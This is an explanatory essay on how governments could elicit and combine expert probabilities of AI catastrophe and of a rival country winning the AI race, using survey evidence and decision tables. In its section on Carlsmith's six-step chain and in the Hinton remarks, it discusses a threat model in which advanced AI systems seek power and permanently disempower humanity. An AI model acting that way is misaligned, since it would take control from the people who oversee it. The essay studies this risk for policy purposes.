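# Combining people's probabilities of AI catastrophe and of a rival winning the AI race to make decisions

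## What these probabilities are and what a decision needs from them

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers, executives and officials now estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause one, usually called p(doom). Many of them also have in mind a probability of rival victory, meaning that the other country is first to build AI that gives it lasting, decisive power, but they write this number down less often. In most published discussion the two countries are the United States and China, and officials in either can estimate both probabilities, treating the other country as the rival.

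Both probabilities bear on the same decision. A government whose companies are near the front of AI development can race by removing obstacles so they can go as fast as possible, hold back by slowing its own developers whatever the rival does, or seek an agreement under which both countries slow down. The companies face much the same choice, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described as one between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control.

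Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, discussed the agreement option in an essay in September 2026. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, quotes his warning that if the United States greatly restrained itself, believing China would do the same, and China then defected, the result could be Chinese geopolitical dominance. Amodei therefore says an agreement would need either "ironclad verifiability" or limits mild enough that a breach would not be militarily fatal. The quoted passage contains no numbers, but its argument depends on at least two probabilities, that China would defect and that a defector would win.

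### Probability, odds and expected value

Nobody can calculate p(doom) from a rate of past AI catastrophes, so it has to be a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly one person believes something will happen. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow exactly as much as a ticket that pays $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn where 30 of the 100 balls are red. Their subjective probability of rain is 30%.

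*Odds* carry the same information in another form. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$$o = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Converting to odds matters most near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look close, but as odds they are 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence that is about a hundred times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

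A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming another happens. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 2040, and a 10% chance that someone builds it by then and it kills everyone. Their conditional probability of extinction, assuming someone builds superintelligence by 2040, is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. This person could honestly give either 10% or 20% as their p(doom).

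*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one thousandth of the world's population. This number does not depend on the starting probability, so a cut from 30% to 29.9% saves as many expected lives as a cut from 1% to 0.9%. Somebody deciding whether to fund the work therefore needs to know the size of the cut much more than the level of the risk.

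### One probability for each action

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, defended his own estimate of the risk from AI by telling the Guardian that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The comparison persuades because listeners assume, without noticing, that they have almost no chance of dying in a bus crash if they stay at the stop. A government that holds back from building AI has no such assurance. If a rival keeps building, everyone may still face the risk, with the rival controlling how the AI is developed.

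So the decision needs a probability of catastrophe *if we race*, another *if we hold back* and another *if we seek an agreement*, and the same again for rival victory. A single unconditional p(doom) is a blend of these. Writing $C$ for catastrophe and $a$ for the action the government takes,

$$P(C) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(C \mid a)$$

The weights $P(a)$ are the forecaster's guesses about what the government will do. An outside observer can reasonably use them, but they are close to useless to the government because it is trying to choose what to do.

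An invented example shows how much harm the blending can do. Two advisers, Ana and Ben, both give a 60% probability that the government will race, 20% that it will hold back and 20% that it will seek an agreement. They agree about the rival and score outcomes the same way, with −100 for catastrophe, −20 for a rival victory without a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. Ana thinks speed is the main danger, while Ben thinks a rival left to build first would be more careless and an agreement would do little to make the technology safer.

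| | Race | Hold back | Seek an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, according to Ana | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, according to Ben | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Rival victory without catastrophe, according to both | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected value on Ana's numbers | −17 | −18 | −8 |
| Expected value on Ben's numbers | −13 | −24 | −14 |

Ana's p(doom) is 0.6 × 13% + 0.2 × 8% + 0.2 × 3% = 10%. Ben's is also 10%, and both put the probability of rival victory at 27%. They would give identical answers on a questionnaire that covered only these two probabilities, yet Ana should recommend an agreement and Ben should recommend racing.

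The same table can show Amodei's point about verification. Suppose that under an agreement the rival has a 20% chance of cheating, and that it has a 75% chance of winning if it cheats and a 12.5% chance if it complies. Its overall chance of winning is then the 25% in the table. If inspections cut the chance of cheating to 4%, the rival's chance of winning falls to 15%. On Ben's numbers, the expected value of an agreement rises from −14 to −12, so he should now favor an agreement even though his p(doom) hasn't changed.

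To decide on an action, a government needs the probability of catastrophe that would *result* from it, with the rest of the world as it stands when the government chooses. A forecaster asked for the probability of catastrophe "if we seek an agreement" might instead reason that governments will only sign one after a terrifying accident, so if there is an agreement, AI has probably already turned out to be dangerous. That can be a sound forecast, but it can make agreements look riskier than they are, because the agreement didn't cause the danger.

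The values can differ too. Ronacher, who quotes Amodei to disagree with him, does not expect AI to cause extinction and, as a European, is glad to have the models that Chinese companies give away. Someone with that outlook would fill in most of the table differently, including the scores.

### The term and the people who have given a figure

The term p(doom) seems to come from a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that frightening the public might simply be good marketing. For years the term stayed among AI researchers and the forum's readers. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

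The term "p(doom)" has never had one fixed meaning. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but adds that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term, partly because it can refer to death by AI within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after superintelligence arrives, and these could have very different probabilities.

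Hinton's range of 10 to 20% has been reported as the probability of several different events. According to Fortune, Hinton gave it in April 2025 as the chance that AI systems "take over". A takeover need not kill anyone. It could end in disempowerment, where humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Hinton gave the same range on CNN in August 2026, calling such estimates guesswork. Later accounts described it as the chance of human extinction (Axios), societal collapse (Scribner) and AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades (Constantin).

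In a BBC Newsnight interview on September 9, 2026, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate for the death of all humans and said that 1% would be silly, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). If 10% is about right for extinction and 10 to 20% for takeover, either Hinton thinks that a large share of takeovers would kill everybody, or the numbers are too rough to distinguish extinction from takeover. The second seems likelier. In June 2024, Hinton had also explained that the 10 to 20% was adjusted for what other experts believe, and that the unadjusted figure was above 50%.

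Amodei's figure runs from 10 to 25%. He had already given the upper end in public before September 17, 2025, when an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said "I really hate that term" before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so "really, really badly" presumably covers a good deal besides extinction.

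In the same article, Axios gave a figure "as high as 20%" for Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, but didn't say which outcome or date he had in mind. The accompanying quote from Musk, from July 2025, contains no number. In it, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had come to terms with wanting to be alive to see it even if it was not.

The two ends of the spread come from computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner's account from September 2026. In the same account, Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, declines to give a figure. He says any guess is a wild one, but doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers who have a probability for nuclear holocaust can take his remark to put doom well below it, though LeCun may have a different probability of nuclear war in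 mind.

### September 2026

Until September 2026, these figures circulated mostly among people who already followed AI. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the ..." he wrote. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees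 were more concerned. Fortune (2026) noted that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People inside the laboratories had given warnings before. That July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. A later article in Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and named Hubinger's public backing as one thing that set Coxon's apart. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many readers took it for a blunder or for fear marketing. Tyler had voiced the same suspicion in 2009, in the comment that gave rise to the term.

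Hubinger's p(doom) of "greater than 10%" is well specified compared with most, because it names the event (all humans die), the cause and a deadline. But it is a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it. GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low". The worry was about systems that might soon improve themselves, and Hubinger did not explain how the deaths would come about. Details were soon lost in the retelling. 凤凰网 credited the figure to Coxon, and a TPT broadcast changed "greater than 10%" to "roughly 10 percent".

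Hubinger's number isn't conditional on any action, so a government can't use it to compare a decade in which the companies race with one in which they slow down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave no number but did give a condition. He wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expected humans to lose control of it permanently. A government can use this statement because the condition is something it could try to prevent.

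The rival was part of the argument from the start. Coxon complained, as a reporter explained in the TPT broadcast, that no private company could develop AI safely under the pressure of competition and the race with China, so the government had to step in. Within days Amodei published the essay on pacing and Chinese defection, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk said they wanted to pace development too. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing. On September 23 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10% as "not grounded on science" in an interview covered by *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

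### The order of work

A government that wants to use these probabilities has to take six steps. First, it asks people for them, specifying the outcome, date and action each time. Second, it makes the answers comparable, because averaging Hinton's probability of takeover with Hubinger's probability of extinction doesn't give the probability of either. Third, it combines the answers into one probability for each outcome under each action. Fourth, it judges how much to trust the result, which may mean going back and changing the weights. Fifth, it decides how bad each outcome is relative to the others; the example of Ana and Ben assumed that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a rival victory. Finally, it chooses an action.

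## Asking a person for the probability of an AI catastrophe

People estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by instinct, by comparing AI with past events, or by splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The same person can get very different numbers from different methods, and even from different wordings of the same question.

### Instinct and past cases

Many of the figures that people give in interviews are probably instinctive. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies how to ask for forecasts. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he recounts how a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction.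 Khan replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low number. When asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. That is higher than the 10% chance of a crash at which Hinton thought nobody would board a bus.

Knowing the rate of a similar event can improve a person's estimate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least twenty times too low and her second was quite close.

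Extinction by AI has no such base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that it is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to work out its probability from earlier cases, and that there is no theory from which to deduce one. On this view, past inventions and disasters can teach us something about AI but can't give us a probability. Karger, who is more hopeful, suggests working up to the hard questions through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where a base rate exists but fits less well. These questions could show who still forecasts well as the base rate becomes less relevant, though forecasting the effects of superintelligence would still be a large jump from forecasting lightning deaths.

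### Carlsmith's chain of steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by breaking the question into parts. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a system with a badly chosen goal might try to take power from humans and keep it.

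Carlsmith splits a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 into six steps. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_6)=P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\dots\times P(S_6\mid S_1,\dots,S_5)$$

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
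| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

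Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, so a reader who disagrees with the total can identify which estimates they dispute. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives are weak because collections of specialized systems might handle most tasks. He puts the chance that the damage grows into humanity's total loss of power at only 40%. Damage of $1 trillion, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of that outcome, and the world might respond effectively after a shock of that size.

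The total is sensitive to the estimate for each step. When Carlsmith used low and then high estimates for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he added a note that his probability had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but no single step needs to have changed much. Raising the 65% steps to 74%, the 80% step to 91% and the 40% steps to 46% is enough to reach 10%. A reader who thinks that progress since 2021 has made APS systems certain can replace the 65% for the first step with 100%, which raises the original total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

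The chain is useful to a government mainly because it can show where an action would make a difference. Carlsmith gives 65% to the trillion-dollar damage partly because he expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and others to follow for fear of being left behind. Suppose an adviser thinks that racing would raise this probability to 80% and that an agreement would lower it to 45%. If nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe is 6.3% with a race and 3.6% with an agreement. The adviser should then check whether other steps would change. For instance, an agreement might give people more time to recover from the damage, which would lower the 40% too.

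### Whether long chains bias the answer

A common objection is that a long chain of steps gives a low probability whatever the event. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can get at most 53% from six steps, 28% from twelve and 12% from twenty, even if the twenty steps describe the same event as the six in more detail.

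People also tend to treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and each is equally likely. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will give each of them 50% and get 12.5% for all three. The right answer is

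$$\tfrac12\times0.9^3+\tfrac12\times0.1^3=36.5\%$$

which is nearly three times as much. The steps are correlated, because when one of them happens it suggests that AI is hard to control, and that makes the others likelier.

Carlsmith's formula allows for this because each probability in it is conditional on the earlier steps having come true. But the person filling it in has to raise the later probabilities accordingly, which in the example means giving 50% to the first step, 82% to the next and 89% to the last. Carlsmith concedes that people may not raise them enough, because they may struggle to imagine vividly that the earlier steps have come true.

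A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome:

$$P(C)=P(C\text{ through the chain})+P(C\text{ by any other route})$$

Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound because some power-seeking doesn't fit his steps. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and failures in which no AI seeks power. His 5% is therefore not a complete p(doom), and it shouldn't be averaged with figures that include those cases.

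However, if an event requires many things to go wrong, a person who answers with a single number can easily forget some of them. Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide steps, just as a long one can exaggerate them. When he rewrote his six-step chain with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the length didn't distort his estimate because, as he admits, he deliberately made the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also had doubts because his story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories about the future are usually wrong, and because most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both problems in his numbers, but says he could only do so hazily.

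It is sensible to ask for a direct estimate as well as a chain. If the two differ, the respondent should look for a step whose probability is too low, a route to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or a requirement the respondent overlooked when making the direct estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, go further and ask experts to draw simplified networks of linked events to find the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk.

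### How the wording changes the answer

In the fall of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random.

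| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher probabilities on average. The gap between the means is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Perhaps naming a cause helps people picture the event, which makes it seem more likely.

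Something similar may have happened among AI safety researchers. Their median estimate was 20% for an existential catastrophe due to too little technical research and 30% for one due to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, according to *polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

The 100-year deadline lowered the mean, as it should, but by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Either the researchers think nearly all of the danger falls within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

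Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three versions as mostly consistent, and they are consistent enough to show that many researchers take the risk seriously. A government comparing two actions needs more precision, because a few percentage points can decide which action is best, as they did for the advisers Ana and Ben.

The same survey also asked about catastrophe in a different format. The researchers told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad effects was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the probability. A plausible reason for the lower mean is that respondents had to leave room for the good outcomes,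 which makes it harder to write 60% or 80% for the worst one.

Wording also affects the dates people give. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the answers implied 17 years. When they asked other respondents for the probability by certain years, the answers implied 34 years. Combining both formats gave a 50% chance by 2047 for machines that can do all *tasks*, but only by 2116 for machines that can do all *occupations*, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The wording may not explain all of that gap, because only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

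The main question also combines extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. As some evidence that the share is low, it mentions that several respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance. It is therefore wrong to cite the survey as showing a 5% chance that AI kills everybody.

Others have since used modified versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put it to the audience of an event at Harvard, with ranges to choose from and an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". The mean before the event was 50.5%. Most of the difference from 16.2% may be due to who chose to attend, but with so many changes at once, nobody can isolate the effect of the wording.

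These AI Impacts figures are now three years old. The group ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, replying to a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon".

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) discussed threats to humanity for four months. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited online, and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in percent. Their median answer was 5% for extinction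 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers fell between the superforecasters' and the specialists', so they looked reasonable.

The institute then surveyed people from the same pool and showed them ten examples of known probabilities. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn growing up to be US president. This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

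A 5% chance is 750,000 times as large as a 1 in 15 million chance. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government could justify almost any expense to prevent 400 million expected deaths, but hardly any to prevent 530.

Karger's explanation is that people who give a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because daily life gives them little practice with events that rare. They feel that extinction is very unlikely and look for a number to match. They give a small whole number when answering in percentages and one in many millions when comparing extinction with events such as being struck by lightning or becoming president, even though their feeling may be the same in both cases.

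The experiment doesn't establish that the public's true estimate is 1 in 15 million. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When the institute removed the lowest examples in follow-up work, several respondents chose the lowest one left, so their answers depended on where the list stopped. Karger is unsure whether they were badly calibrated or were just trying to say that the risk is very low.

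The first half of the result seems solid, since *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a US median of 5% for extinction this century. The dispute is about what such a 5% means, and whether AI researchers who write it might also mean something far smaller. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, and many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to read as tiny. Grace also knows of only one study that found the huge drop. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those who haven't, although they have had more time to come across other rare events and correct themselves.

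The argument about whole numbers is less convincing than it looks, because the college graduates could also have answered 0% or 1%, and their median was still 5%. With the new format, their median fell to less than one in a million. The comparison with people who have thought more is better evidence, but people who find the risk large are also more likely to keep thinking about it. Giving AI researchers and superforecasters both formats would test this directly. The institute had not done so when Karger gave the interview, but it had begun a large experiment on events with known frequencies to learn which ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities.

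Asking for words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier poll mentioned in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, an estimated 66% of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the same pollsters later asked for the percentage chance of this by 2100, the median answer was 15%. If opinions hadn't shifted and both groups had the same period in mind, at least 16% of adults would call extinction "not at all likely" and also give it a probability of 15% or more.

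### A better question

Researchers have tried many parts of the better question below, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The question should give a date and name one outcome, because an answer about "extinction or disempowerment" can't be split afterwards. It should also state the action the government is considering, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

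A condition is easier to understand in words than in notation. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) presents each conditional probability as a short piece of text next to a scale marked with numbers and verbal expressions, which are included because most people feel more comfortable with them. For AI catastrophe, the poll about "not at all likely" is a good reason to replace the verbal expressions with familiar chance events.

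*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than the same frequency written with larger numbers. It recommends showing several formats and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. A table of coin tosses can follow this advice by including a column that gives every probability as a number out of a million. The table can also include likely events, so that the examples don't all lower the person's answer.

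| What a fair coin does | Percent | As a fraction | Out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads at least once in 3 tosses | 87.5% | 7 in 8 | 875,000 |
| Lands heads once in 1 toss | 50% | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Lands heads 3 times in a row | 12.5% | 1 in 8 | 125,000 |
| Lands heads 5 times in a row | 3.1% | 1 in 32 | 31,250 |
| Lands heads 7 times in a row | 0.8% | 1 in 128 | 7,813 |
| Lands heads 10 times in a row | 0.1% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
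| Lands heads 15 times in a row | 0.003% | 1 in 32,768 | 31 |
| Lands heads 20 times in a row | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 |

Some respondents will probably still pick the bottom row, whatever it says. To find out how many, the person running the survey can give a random half of the respondents a table that stops at ten heads in a row. If the two halves' answers differ greatly, they can't support a decision that depends on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

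Now take a question that an official in Washington might ask: "What's your p(doom) if we do a deal with China?" It leaves the outcome, the date and the contents of the deal to the respondent's imagination. It also invites the mistake of treating the deal as a sign that AI has turned out to be dangerous. A better version would be:

> Suppose that on June 1, 2027 the United States and China sign a treaty as part of a wider trade deal. The treaty limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and lets inspectors into data centers. Nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is, and either country may later cheat. What is the probability that AI causes the death of every human being before January 1, 2047? Count this outcome whether an AI system acts on its own or people use it as a weapon. Write down the first number that comes to mind. Then describe the most likely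 way for this to happen, step by step, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps happened. List any other ways you take seriously. Now look at the coin table and give your final answer, both as a percentage and as "1 in X". An answer of 0% means you are certain it will not happen, and 50% means it is as likely as not. What could you learn that would double your answer, or halve it?

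The explanation of 0% and 50% follows the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), whose respondents read a similar guide before giving probabilities. This explanation may stop some people from writing 0% when they mean "very unlikely". An official in Beijing could use the same text in translation.

Before sending out the question, the official should test it on a few people who think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts does with its questions. If one of them assumes that the treaty bans all AI research, the description needs a sentence saying that it doesn't. The official then needs two more versions, identical except that the opening paragraph describes racing in one and holding back in the other. Each of the three versions also needs a matching question about disempowerment that specifies that humans survive, so that the two outcomes don't overlap and their probabilities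 can be added.

Suppose a respondent first writes 10% and then describes a chain of steps whose probabilities multiply to 2%. The official should show the respondent both numbers and ask why they differ, rather than average them. The respondent might raise one step from 40% to 60%, which brings the chain to 3%, and might remember a separate route through AI-designed viruses and give it another 3%. The final answer is then 6%, and the official knows which judgments it depends on.

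## Asking for the probability that a rival wins the AI race

An official who has asked advisers for the probability of a catastrophe under each action must also ask them about the rival. The question "Who will win the AI race?" is about as vague as "What's your p(doom)?" because people use "winning" to mean at least four different things.

| What winning can mean | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Having the best AI model | Compare scores on a public test |
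| Using AI most widely and gaining the most from it | Compare investment, exports, robots and so on |
| Building the first transformative AI, which can do most skilled work | Agree on a definition and on who decides when a system meets it |
| Gaining lasting domination over other countries | Wait for decades |

The decision depends mainly on whether the rival would gain lasting domination. A country that has the second-best model, or that builds transformative AI a few months late, may be able to catch up, and few people would accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid falling behind for a year. The other kinds of winning matter mainly because they could lead to domination. They are much easier to check, so most published numbers are about them.

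For instance, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Anyone can check this, but the result may depend on which leaderboard they use. In 2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. Yet that June, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones overall, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

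Measures of use and industrial gain conflict even more. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the US rate.

An official can borrow a definition of transformative AI from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. To settle disputes, it asks when more than half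 of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The official only has to add a question about which country the first such system will come from.

### Opinions, ratings and forecasts

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States, 18% called them about equal and 33% were not sure. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, including Britain, France and Canada, a clear majority put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

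If they meant the best model, they were probably wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Some respondents may have been thinking of robots or cheap Chinese apps, since "more advanced" could describe those too.

These polls measure opinions about who is ahead now, so the 36% of Americans who think China is ahead can't be read as a 36% chance that China will win. The polls are more useful for predicting what governments will do. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, so a US government that held back might meet more resistance from Republicans than from Democrats.

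Answers between 0 and 100 are not always probabilities either. In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked foreign policy experts how widely the ability to build frontier AI would be spread by 2035. They answered on a slider from 0, for two or three actors, to 100, for dozens. Of the 362 responses that Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 46% were on the side of concentration and 54% on the side of diffusion. An expert who chose 70 was predicting a fairly wide spread, rather than giving a 70% probability to anything.

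The split still matters for whether a rival wins, because one country would struggle to dominate the others if dozens of actors could build equally good AI. Only 10% of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average near the middle would reflect very few respondents' views. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects progress to keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap.

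CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, came closer to asking about a rival's victory in a multiple-choice question about the most likely state of frontier AI in 2035. One option was "China dominance", with the United States falling significantly behind. The write-up gives no figures for this question, and any figures would only show the share of people who thought each outcome most likely. If everybody gave China a 40% chance of dominance and the United States 60%, China's share would be zero.

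A survey by the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, has the same limitation. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 47% of 447 respondents expected the United States to lead in technological innovation in 2036 and 44% expected China to. Around nine in ten expected the two countries to compete in a divided world, while 7% thought the United States would be the world's dominant power and 4% thought China would. Of all the questions in these surveys, the one about dominance comes closest to asking whether a rival wins the AI race, but a country could dominate in 2036 for reasons unrelated to AI, and could lose its position in 2040. The respondents also included 231 US citizens but only one Chinese citizen, according to the appendix of the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026).

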